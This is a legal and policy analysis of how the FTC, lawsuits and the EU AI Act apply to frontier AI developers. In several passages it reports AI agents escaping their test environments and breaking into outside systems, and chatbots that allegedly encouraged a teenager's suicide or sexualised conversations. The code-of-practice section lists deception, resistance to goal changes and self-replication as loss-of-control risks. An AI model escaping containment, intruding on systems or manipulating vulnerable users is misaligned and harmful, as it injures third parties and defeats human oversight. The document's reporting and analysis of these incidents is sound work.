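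A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury. By contrast, a garage that advertises a brake inspection and skips it has deceived its customers even if no one is hurt. If the garage had made no claim about brakes, the commission would probably have to show that its work was likely to hurt people.

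### Operation AI Comply and Rytr

In September 2024 the commission, then led by the Democrat Lina Khan, announced Operation AI Comply, a set of cases against five companies. Three of the cases involved deceptive business opportunities, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Another was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's.

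Andrew Ferguson, the Republican Trump made chairman in January 2025, continued to bring cases like these. That April the commission accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 percent accurate, when independent testing had found it 53 percent accurate on general-purpose text. In August the commission sued Air AI over claims about how much small businesses could earn with its products.

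The fifth company in Operation AI Comply was Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Khan's majority argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive, and that offering such a tool was unfair. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on selling any service for writing reviews. Ferguson and a fellow Republican, Melissa Holyoak, dissented.

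In December 2025, a year after the ban began, Ferguson and Mark Meador, by then the only commissioners, lifted it with Rytr's consent. Inside Privacy noted that this was the first time the commission had acted on an instruction in Trump's AI Action Plan to review old orders that burden AI innovation.

The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* rejected both of Khan's theories. The commissioners wrote that a company can be liable for giving others the means to deceive if it supplies misleading marketing material, if its product is inherently deceptive, or if it knows or should know that a particular customer will use the product to break Section 5. The complaint against Rytr did not fit any of these situations, since it did not allege that anyone had published a false review. The unfairness theory failed because the complaint did not show a likely injury or weigh it against the tool's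 benefits. Ferguson had written in his dissent that Khan's reasoning would equally condemn the makers of pencils and typewriters.

This reasoning supports few cases about the misuse of frontier models. A developer is not liable merely because a general-purpose model could help a terrorist. Even a developer that knew about the terrorist might not be liable, because the theory concerns customers who violate Section 5 by deceiving consumers, not customers who build weapons.

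| Theory | Example | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| False claims about what an AI product can do | DoNotPay, Workado | Used by both administrations |
| False promises of earnings from AI | Air AI and three cases in Operation AI Comply | Used by both administrations |
| Supplying a tool that others might misuse | Rytr | Rejected, unless the company knows or should know of the misuse |
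| Unfairness based on possible misuse | Rytr | Rejected without evidence of likely injury |
| Secretly steering a model's answers | Proposed policy statement of July 2026 | No known case |

None of these positions has much support from judges. TechFreedom (2026), a think tank generally wary of regulation, wrote in a letter to the commission that none of the agency's consumer cases on AI appeared to have produced a decision on the merits. A future commission could therefore revive the theories in the Rytr case, and a court could still reject those that both parties accept.

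### Questions about chatbots and children

In September 2025 the commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Snap, to answer questions about companion chatbots and children. It relied on Section 6(b) of the Act, which lets it demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Concern for children led the Republican commission to ask, among other things, how the companies tested their chatbots for harm before and after release. Such an inquiry does not require a company to do any testing.

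Ferguson's record on this subject is mixed. Shortly before he became chairman, he dissented when the commission referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department. He argued that the complaint, which is not public, misread Section 5 and conflicted with the First Amendment. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) suspects that Ferguson is more eager to pursue chatbots with progressive opinions than chatbots that harm children. Moriarty, who advised Khan at the commission, concedes there may be another explanation.

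### The investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

On September 30, 2026, the day after the White House accord, the commission confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies over dangers to consumers. The investigation had been under way for months, according to a New York Post report cited in *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (Associated Press, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that it also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. By mid-October the commission had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026).

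The investigation reportedly concerns safety controls on AI agents, the handling of consumer data, and the incidents in which agents escaped their test environments. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* describes the investigation as a change of position for Ferguson, who had long been sceptical of applying consumer law to advanced AI before anyone had shown harm. At a Reuters event on September 25, Ferguson said it was too early for new laws, and that companies should not avoid liability by talking about agents as if they were people. He compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to.

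This can be reconciled with his position on Rytr, because Rytr's customers decided what to do with its reviews, while OpenAI and Anthropic were running the agents themselves when the agents broke into other systems. It is less clear which part of Section 5 the companies might have violated, because the owners of those systems were not buying anything from the developers and had not relied on their claims. The commission could argue that the break-ins were unfair, but it would have to show substantial injury to consumers. It could also compare the incidents with what the companies had told their own customers about safety. There is no public sign that it had brought a case against either company by early December.

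The investigation has taken consumer protection further against frontier developers than any earlier use of Section 5. It also shows that consumer-protection arguments can appeal to officials who do not want new rules. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that were asking for regulation while seeking antitrust exemptions to let them agree on limits to development. He maintains for now that existing law is enough, and if it is, Congress has less reason to pass a frontier AI bill.

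### Using the ban on deception against state laws

Trump's December 2025 executive order told the commission to explain when the ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". The deadline was March 11, 2026, but the commission did not publish a proposal until July 1. Ferguson and Meador approved it 2–0.

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) sets out the argument that AI companies promise their users, openly or by implication, a system that tries to give accurate answers and do what the user wants. A company that secretly steers its model towards some other goal, such as an ideological one, therefore misleads its users. Ordinary mistakes by a model do not count as deception. A company cannot excuse hidden steering by saying that a state required it, because federal law overrides a state law that requires deception.

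The commission's main example is Colorado, whose original AI law required companies to guard against discriminatory results in areas such as hiring and lending. The FTC (2026) said in its announcement that the law "appears to coerce companies" into altering outputs to suit the state's ideology. Colorado had already replaced that law with a narrower one, but the commission thinks the new version raises similar concerns.

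This argument is weak because the commission also accepts disclosure as a defence. A company that obeys Colorado's law and clearly tells its users so has deceived nobody, so the two laws do not conflict. The International Center for Law & Economics told the commission that it knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to comply with both state and federal law. EPIC (2026) rejected as false the suggestion that obeying state AI laws may be deceptive. That leaves a looser doctrine, under which a state law is invalid if it obstructs the purposes of a federal one. Moriarty points out that Ferguson himself called this "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general.

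The proposal is still a warning to states, because a company can cite it in court and the state then has to pay lawyers to respond. It threatens laws on discrimination more than laws on frontier models. SB 53, for example, does not tell developers how a model should answer questions. A state law that barred models from explaining how to grow a pathogen would be closer to the commission's target, though a model that refuses openly is not deceiving anyone.

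The commission stopped taking comments on July 31, and there is no public sign that it has adopted a final version. Moriarty thinks the proposal may end up increasing federal regulation, because under it, selling a chatbot implies so many promises. He argues that, by the same reasoning, users can expect a company to keep their data reasonably secure and to recommend products in their interest rather than an advertiser's.

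### A broken safety promise

Suppose a developer's published safety plan contains the sentence "Before we release a new model, an outside laboratory will test whether it can help make biological weapons." The laboratory is fully booked and a competitor is about to launch, so the developer releases its next model without the test but leaves the plan on its website.

The claim is now likely to mislead, because anyone who reads the plan will think the laboratory has tested the model. The commission has long treated a failure to perform promised services as deceptive. It would have a much weaker case if the developer had written that it "aims to" arrange outside tests, or had kept the right to skip them when rushed. If the developer had prominently changed the plan before the release, there would have been no false statement for the commission to act on.

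The reasonable-consumer requirement is easily met here, because most people would take "will test" to mean that the test happens, and misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough. A business that buys access to the model may know more about such plans than a teenager does, but it would read this sentence the same way.

The main dispute would be over materiality. The commission would start with a presumption that the claim is material, because it is express and concerns safety. But in the usual safety case, such as one about tyres, the buyer's own life is at risk, whereas the victims of a biological weapon would mostly be people who had never used the model. The developer could commission a survey showing that customers choose a chatbot for its price and the quality of its answers, and do not care about tests for pathogens. The commission could reply with testimony from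 business customers who had asked for the plan before signing a contract, or with advertisements in which the developer boasted about its testing. It would not have to show that the customers' concern was rational, since it takes their preferences as given.

The commission also does not have to prove that any consumer read the plan or relied on it. The FTC asks whether a practice is likely to mislead, "rather than whether it causes actual deceptions". A customer who sued the developer for fraud would usually have to prove reliance, which would be difficult with a long technical document that hardly anyone opens. The FTC has an advantage there, but it must still show that the statement was material, and a court might doubt that a sentence on page 40 of such a document had affected anyone's choice.

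The commission would probably win if the developer had advertised its safety tests. If the promise appeared only in the plan, the result would be uncertain. The commission would then have a reason to add an unfairness claim, but it would need evidence that releasing an untested model was likely to cause substantial injury, and the best source of that evidence is the test the developer didn't run.

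### A developer that promised nothing

A second developer releases an equally capable model, also without testing it for biological risks. This developer has published no plan and never mentions safety in its advertising.

The commission would have to base a deception case on the developer's silence. Selling a product implies that it is fit for its purpose, so hiding a defect that makes it unfit can be deceptive. But a model that could help someone make a weapon may still be fit for ordinary uses such as writing emails. In the International Harvester case, which concerned tractors that could spurt hot fuel, the commission's staff argued more broadly that offering a product implies a basic level of safety. The commissioners refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive because, as Moriarty recounts, the concept would then expand "virtually without limits". They instead found the company's silence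 unfair, and they could point to people who had been burned.

If no one was injured, the silent developer would probably be safe under both parts of Section 5. It behaved no better than the first developer and was less open, yet it faces less legal risk. A company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that the company should promise as little as possible.

A law like SB 53 makes large developers publish a plan, which gives the commission a statement to enforce. It also makes breaking the plan a violation in itself, so California's attorney general need not argue about what consumers think. If Congress blocked the state duty without replacing it, the commission would lose many of the statements it could check, though it might still have the voluntary ones. Zweifel-Keegan argues that the commission can enforce the commitments in the White House accord if the companies break them. But those commitments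 are short and general, so a company could dispute what each one required.

### What the commission can do to a company

The usual remedy for deception is an order to stop. The first developer could comply by doing the promised tests, but it could also delete the promise, which would end the deception without making its model safer. The commission can ask for more in a settlement. Its privacy orders have often required a company to hire an outside assessor for twenty years. A similar order on model testing would resemble the independent audit in the ranking of frontier provisions, but it would bind only one company, and only after it had broken a promise.

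The commission has a harder time getting money from companies. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its most convenient way of recovering consumers' losses in court. Large penalties normally follow when a company violates an existing order. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the commission accused it of breaking a 2012 privacy order. California could immediately seek a fine of up to $1 million for the broken promise in the example.

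The commission also has limited staff. In May 2025 Ferguson told Congress that he planned to cut it from about 1,300 people to about 1,100, who cover mergers as well as consumer protection. In early October 2026, while the commission was preparing subpoenas for the most advanced AI companies, it also took action against a group of car dealers, a seller of contact lenses and a martial arts franchise, according to the *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026). Judging whether a developer has tested a model properly requires specialists, whom the AI companies also want to hire.

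### The president's control

Congress designed the commission to be partly independent. No more than three of its five commissioners can belong to the same party, and the law allowed the president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, because her service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities", according to the termination letter quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*. She sued and won in the lower court.

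On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the firing was lawful, Michigan Public reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The decision, Trump v. Slaughter, overruled a 1935 precedent, Humphrey's Executor, and struck down the limits on removing commissioners, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*. A president can now dismiss any commissioner over a policy disagreement.

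Trump could therefore end the investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic by replacing the people in charge of it, or press them to treat one company more harshly than another. The commission has no Democrats, so nobody inside it has both the rank and the motive to object in public. The next president could replace the commissioners on the first day, withdraw the statement on state laws and bring back the theories from the Rytr case. Section 5 has been in force in some form since 1914 and would very likely survive such a change, but an advocate who relies on it for frontier safety would have to persuade each new administration to use it.

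## Lawsuits by parents and states against chatbot makers

A president can now end a Federal Trade Commission investigation but cannot stop a parent or state attorney general from suing an AI company. Since 2024, families have sued chatbot makers over suicides and killings, mostly under product-liability law, which makes sellers pay when a defective product injures someone. In September 2026, Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. No court is publicly known to have ordered any developer to change how it builds or tests a frontier model.

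### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Orlando, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to invented characters. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, which she said had helped develop the technology. She alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human and keep children talking, that the characters drew her son into sexual conversations, and that the company did not warn parents.

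The companies asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. In May 2025 she let most of the claims go ahead. She was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas in its conversations. This distinction is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the danger usually comes from what it writes.

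In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling. Plaintiffs in other cases can cite the ruling, but it does not bind other judges.

### Design, warnings and causation

Courts commonly use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, the plaintiff must show that the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, the court asks whether the design's dangers outweigh its benefits, and the plaintiff usually points to a safer design that the company could reasonably have used. Florida's courts rely mainly on consumer expectations and do not require proof of an alternative design. A California plaintiff can use either test, and under the risk-utility test the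 company must prove that the benefits justify the risk.

A plaintiff who claims failure to warn must prove that the company knew or should have known of a danger, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would probably have prevented the injury. To support the last point, a parent might testify that she would have taken the phone away if she had been warned. The claim gives companies little reason to change how they develop their products, since they can often deal with it by adding a warning.

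Both claims also require causation. The defect must have been a substantial factor in the injury, and the company must have been able to foresee that kind of injury. Defendants usually reply that a suicide or a shooting was somebody else's decision. In a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company also raises a free speech defence, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

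These design and warning claims are often strict liability claims, which depend on the state of the product, however careful its maker was. Negligence depends on the maker's conduct, so it addresses testing most directly. But to link a skipped test to the injury, the plaintiff must show that the test would probably have found the fault and that a reasonable company would then have fixed it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

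Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court in August 2025, four months after their son Adam's death. They alleged that ChatGPT had helped him plan his suicide and discouraged him from confiding in his family. According to the parents, OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content but never ended a conversation.

The Raines' most relevant claim for frontier regulation concerns the testing of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. OpenAI released it in May 2024, a day before a Google event. The Raines alleged that the company had moved the launch up to beat Google, squeezed months of safety testing into one week, and overruled staff who wanted more time. They also said that OpenAI had tested the model mainly on single prompts, whereas Adam's conversations went on for months. Around the time of the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards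 could become less reliable in long conversations, so testing long conversations might have revealed the fault. This could connect the testing to the harm, as a negligence claim requires.

OpenAI denied in November 2025 that it had caused the death. It argued that Adam had misused the product and broken its terms, which barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. It added that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that his suicidal thoughts began before he used it. Most of this defence is about causation, so it could succeed even if a week of testing was far too short. No verdict or settlement is publicly known.

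The family asked for damages, age verification, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor. Advocates of frontier AI regulation also want audits, but the ones the family requested would check only whether OpenAI had adopted the safeguards against self-harm.

### Florida's complaint

James Uthmeier, Florida's Republican attorney general, sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) makes ten claims.

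| Legal basis | Claims | Main allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | 4 | OpenAI misled users about safety, offered children a dangerous product and collected their data without parents' consent |
| Negligence and gross negligence | 2 | It designed and tested ChatGPT carelessly |
| Strict liability | 2 | ChatGPT has a defective design and lacks adequate warnings |
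| Fraudulent misrepresentation | 1 | OpenAI falsely described ChatGPT as safe for teenagers |
| Public nuisance | 1 | ChatGPT harms public health and safety |

Florida's civil suit against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT answered the Florida State University gunman's questions about his weapon and the campus before he killed two people and wounded six, and that it advised the killer of two University of South Florida graduate students. The state also alleges addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers. Prosecutors opened a separate criminal investigation after reading the gunman's chat logs, according to a press release from the Florida Attorney General. OpenAI responded to the civil suit by listing its protections for minors, such as a tool that predicts a user's age, according to Law360's *Florida AG Sues OpenAI, Says ChatGPT Is Aiding Violence*.

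Parts of the complaint are about frontier development. Florida repeats the story of GPT-4o's one-week evaluation, and alleges that OpenAI promised 20 percent of its computing power to research on controlling advanced AI but delivered 1 or 2 percent. In its design claim, the state lists "the extinction of humanity" as a risk of ChatGPT, citing OpenAI's own leaders. As an alternative design, it suggests OpenAI could have followed its scientists' advice on safety testing and kept its safety teams.

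The allegations about testing fit awkwardly under product law and would fit better in the state's negligence claim. A research team is not a feature of a chatbot, and a test makes the product safer only if the company acts on the result. A court could consider the risk of extinction when it weighs the product's dangers against its benefits, but the state also needs an actual injury, and the injuries it describes came from conversations.

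At first Florida sought damages, civil penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and permanent orders against deceptive practices and against collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent. It did not yet ask for a ban on new models.

### The fight over which court

OpenAI moved Florida's case to a federal court in Fort Pierce, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon, according to *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (WQCS, 2026). Florida had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law, as a standard for what counts as unfair, but had expressly disclaimed any federal claim. Florida's lawyers called OpenAI's arguments for the move "frivolous" and "preposterous", according to *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It* (Mealey's, 2026).

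In September the federal court sent the case back to state court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). The court found that it had no jurisdiction over the state's consumer claims and rejected complete preemption, a rare doctrine under which a federal law covers a subject so fully that state claims on it become federal ones. The ruling settled only which court would hear the case, so OpenAI can still argue in state court that federal law overrides some of the claims.

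### The request to stop new models

On September 28 Uthmeier asked the state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply while the case continues. As described by Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, and by Law360, the state wants the court to make OpenAI:

- stop developing new models without independent safety guardrails
- keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT
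- stop collecting data from children under 13 without parental consent
- stop misrepresenting how safe, reliable and accurate ChatGPT is
- change its human-like manner, including its use of the first person, and stop it from prolonging conversations.

The first request and most of the evidence for it are new. The state cites the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, the coding service RubyGems and an Australian health site, along with attempted break-ins at US government websites. It also cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Walker and Lotz (2026) report in *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused harm. Uthmeier still presented the motion mainly as consumer and child protection: "Stop calling it safe. Stop pretending it's human.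 Stop selling it to kids."

Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI had in effect endorsed the order, writing, "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." Altman had publicly agreed with a call to slow development, and on September 25 OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models. On the day of the motion, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, Lau and colleagues report. The pause makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that stopping is impossible, but it also lets the company argue that an urgent order is unnecessary. OpenAI's spokesman answered that the company would work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The objection is reasonable because the order would leave OpenAI's competitors free to continue.

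No ruling on the motion is publicly known. To get a temporary injunction in Florida, a plaintiff normally has to show a substantial likelihood of winning, irreparable harm, the lack of another adequate remedy, and a benefit to the public. The court could find that the requests about children meet all four requirements and still refuse the one about new models. The known victims of the break-ins were mostly organizations outside Florida, while the state's complaint is about ChatGPT's effects on Floridians. OpenAI is based in California, so the judge would also have to consider how far Florida's consumer law can control work done there. The order would also need to specify details such as who chooses the independent experts and what tests a model has to pass.

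Florida can reply that OpenAI puts its new models into ChatGPT, which millions of Floridians use. This argument would justify a narrower order requiring outside tests before OpenAI offers a new model in the state. The full request would belong near the top of the five-step ranking of frontier provisions and would apply earlier than a power to block release. But it is still only a request, and it would bind only OpenAI.

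### What lawsuits can change

Lawsuits can reveal documents that companies would never publish. Florida's complaint quotes the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the sworn testimony of Ilya Sutskever, its former chief scientist. Both became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. Musk could afford to go to trial. A grieving family has more reason to accept a settlement, which usually ends the exchange of documents, and courts often let companies keep sensitive records sealed even when a case continues. The Florida complaint's account of GPT-4o's testing comes largely from press reports.

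Lawsuits can expose companies to much larger penalties than frontier AI laws do. Florida alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in the state are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one wilful violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's SB 53. But courts may count violations differently, and even $200 million is small relative to OpenAI's valuation of more than $850 billion, according to the complaint. A company facing such a penalty would probably introduce strict age checks long before it slowed its research.

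So far, the companies have changed their existing products. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting minors have open-ended conversations with its characters. OpenAI added parental controls a month after the Raines sued, and it retired GPT-4o in February 2026. The lawsuits probably contributed, although legislators and journalists were pressing the companies at the same time. None of these changes required a developer to test whether its next model could help with weapons or escape human control.

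Lawsuits can also discourage caution. In September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, according to Lau and colleagues. Other suits have no injured user as a plaintiff. Nonprofit groups are suing companies including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, accusing them of knowingly building technology that poses catastrophic risks, according to a news summary in CBS News' *OpenAI countersues Apple over allegations of stealing trade secrets*. Those groups will probably find it harder than the Raines did to show that the companies have already injured them.

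### The AI LEAD Act

Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products under federal law, whereas Conway's ruling on that question covered only one app in one case. Injured people, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue developers for careless design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, or selling a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition. A business using someone else's model could also be liable if it substantially changed or deliberately misused the model.

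The act would stop developers from using their terms of service to avoid liability, which would weaken defences like OpenAI's in the Raine case. It would also let states keep stronger protections, which matters in Florida because the federal design claim would generally require proof of a reasonable alternative design.

The bill has no compute threshold and requires no safety plan, audit or test before release, so it contains no frontier provision. It could still influence testing, because a developer accused of careless design would want records showing it had looked for the danger. But a plaintiff could sue under it only after an injury, a serious weakness if the first injury is a catastrophe. The bill has not become law and will expire with this Congress in January. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley will need a new Democratic partner to reintroduce it.

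## The European Union's AI Act as product-safety law

The AI LEAD Act would define AI systems as products so that people injured by them could sue the makers. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also treats AI as a product, but it follows the EU's rules on toys and machinery, which require manufacturers to deal with dangers before they sell a product. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine frontier developers and make them withdraw a model from the market. No American law in force gives a government that much power over a frontier model. But product law normally applies to things on sale, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's Act covers the AI agents that escaped during testing in the summer of 2026.

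### Why the Act rests on Article 114

The EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. They have kept national security for themselves, and no treaty article gives the EU a general power to prevent technological disasters. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national laws so that the single market works properly. If France and Germany set different safety rules for the same AI product, a company might not be able to sell one version in both. Legislators gave this reason for EU-wide rules in the Act's recitals, the introductory paragraphs, which EU Monitor reproduces. They based only a few rules, such as those on police use of facial recognition, on a separate article about data protection.

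A law based on Article 114 must have a genuine trade purpose. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice annulled a ban on tobacco advertising, partly because banning cigarette brands on posters and ashtrays did not help trade between countries. But such a law can still be strict, since the article requires the Commission to aim for a high level of protection when it proposes rules on health, safety or consumers.

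European advocates of binding rules therefore had fewer ways to frame their case than American advocates did. A law openly about national security would have invited a challenge from any member state that saw it as an intrusion. The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) bases that exclusion on the member states' powers under the treaties. The Act still covers the civilian uses of a commercial model that an army also uses.

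### The borrowed machinery

Suppose a company wants to sell a power saw in the EU. The law sets general safety requirements, and European standards bodies turn them into technical standards. If the company follows the standards, the authorities presume that the saw meets the requirements. Before selling the saw, the company carries out a conformity assessment, a documented check that in some cases an independent body has to do instead. The company then puts the CE mark on the saw. National market surveillance authorities inspect products on sale and can order dangerous ones off the market.

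The AI Act applies the same steps to AI systems, which it sorts by risk. It bans a few practices, such as exploiting children's vulnerabilities in harmful ways. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment. These include AI safety components in products such as toys and medical devices, and systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Users must be told that a chatbot is not human, and the Act adds hardly any new duties for most other systems. The legal scholar Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, describes the Act as essentially product-safety law.

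A system's risk class under the Act depends largely on its intended purpose. That works for a program that ranks job applicants, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose to assess.

### How general-purpose models came in

The Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, covered only applications of AI. Bertuzzi (2026) writes in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* that policymakers decided to cover the underlying models after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. EU governments had started on the subject before the launch, though ChatGPT made it urgent. Their joint position, adopted six days after the launch, on December 6, 2022, already had a short chapter on general-purpose systems, but the chapter left most of the details for later.

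The European Parliament added duties for the models themselves in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct would be enough for these models. The compromise of December 9 set modest duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. These duties are in Articles 51 to 55.

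| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 51 | Presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has systemic risk, and lets the Commission designate others |
| 52 | Requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will |
| 53 | Requires all developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform businesses that build on them, have a copyright policy and summarize the training data |
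| 54 | Requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it |
| 55 | Requires developers of systemic-risk models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect them against theft and tampering |

A developer can argue that its model is less capable than the amount of computation suggests. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if the Commission accepts the argument, the extra duties end when it notifies the developer. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so objecting does not delay them.

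Article 55 is much shorter than California's SB 53 and leaves most of the details open. For example, it requires evaluations using "standardised protocols", though hardly any existed for dangers such as loss of control. Standards bodies would have supplied such details for a product like a saw, but standards for frontier models were not ready, so the legislators provided for a code of practice to be used until they were.

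### What the code of practice adds

Independent experts, Yoshua Bengio among them, wrote the code, and the Commission endorsed it in August 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that does not sign has to show some other way of meeting the same legal duties. The chapter on safety and security turns Article 55 into a procedure:

1. The developer writes a safety framework that says how it will assess risks and which levels of risk it will accept.
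2. It identifies the model's systemic risks. Four are compulsory subjects: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.
3. It tests the model for each of them. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators, unless a similar model has already proved safe or it cannot find qualified ones.
4. It compares the results with its own limits, and goes ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
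5. It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models, a report on the model by the time of release.
6. It keeps monitoring the model and reports serious incidents. The deadline is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer therefore has to look for abilities and tendencies in the model that might lead to this, such as deception, resistance to changes in its goals, and self-replication. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must describe how it has used the model to build,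 oversee or evaluate other models.

The fourth step has the strongest wording, because it covers development and internal use as well as release. Its weakness, which SB 53 shares, is that the developer decides which risks are acceptable. However, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself and demand changes if it finds a serious risk, while California's attorney general can only check whether a developer followed its plan and met its other duties under SB 53.

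Most of the leading Western developers signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Meta complained that the code went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with Article 55 for any model it offers in the EU.

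### A model used only inside its developer

Companies often use a model internally for months before they release it, and they could keep one internal indefinitely. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use. The AI Act does not directly mention internal use, so whether the Act covers it depends on several provisions that support different answers.

The Act applies to developers that place a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means supplying it there for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before that point. Article 2(6), as reproduced by ETO Agora, excludes models that a company builds and uses only for scientific research.

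Recital 97 of the AI Act exempts a company's own model when the company uses it for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect anyone's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise excludes systemic-risk models from this exemption. The Commission's later guidelines treat a model as on the market if the developer uses it internally in a way that is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU.

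| Use of a model above 10^25 operations | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| Training and testing before release | Mostly not, though the developer must notify the Commission, and its risk assessment must cover development if it later releases the model in the EU |
| Helping to run a service for European customers | Yes, according to the guidelines |
| Choosing among job applicants in Europe | Yes, according to the guidelines, since it affects their rights |
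| Doing the developer's own AI research, with no release planned | Unclear, probably not |

The last row matters most for loss of control, because a model that helps to build its successors could cause serious harm without any customer using it. Pistillo, of Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that the Act covers many such models. In his reading, it applies once a company starts using a model for its own work, unless the company built and used that model solely for scientific research. A general-purpose model that writes code, helps the company's lawyers and also runs experiments would not qualify for that exception.

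This is a sensible way to reconcile the provisions, but some of the Act's wording fits it poorly. The Act defines "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, only for AI systems, not for models. A developer that runs a model in its San Francisco office has not obviously supplied anything to the EU market. Recitals help courts interpret a law but cannot extend it beyond its articles, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

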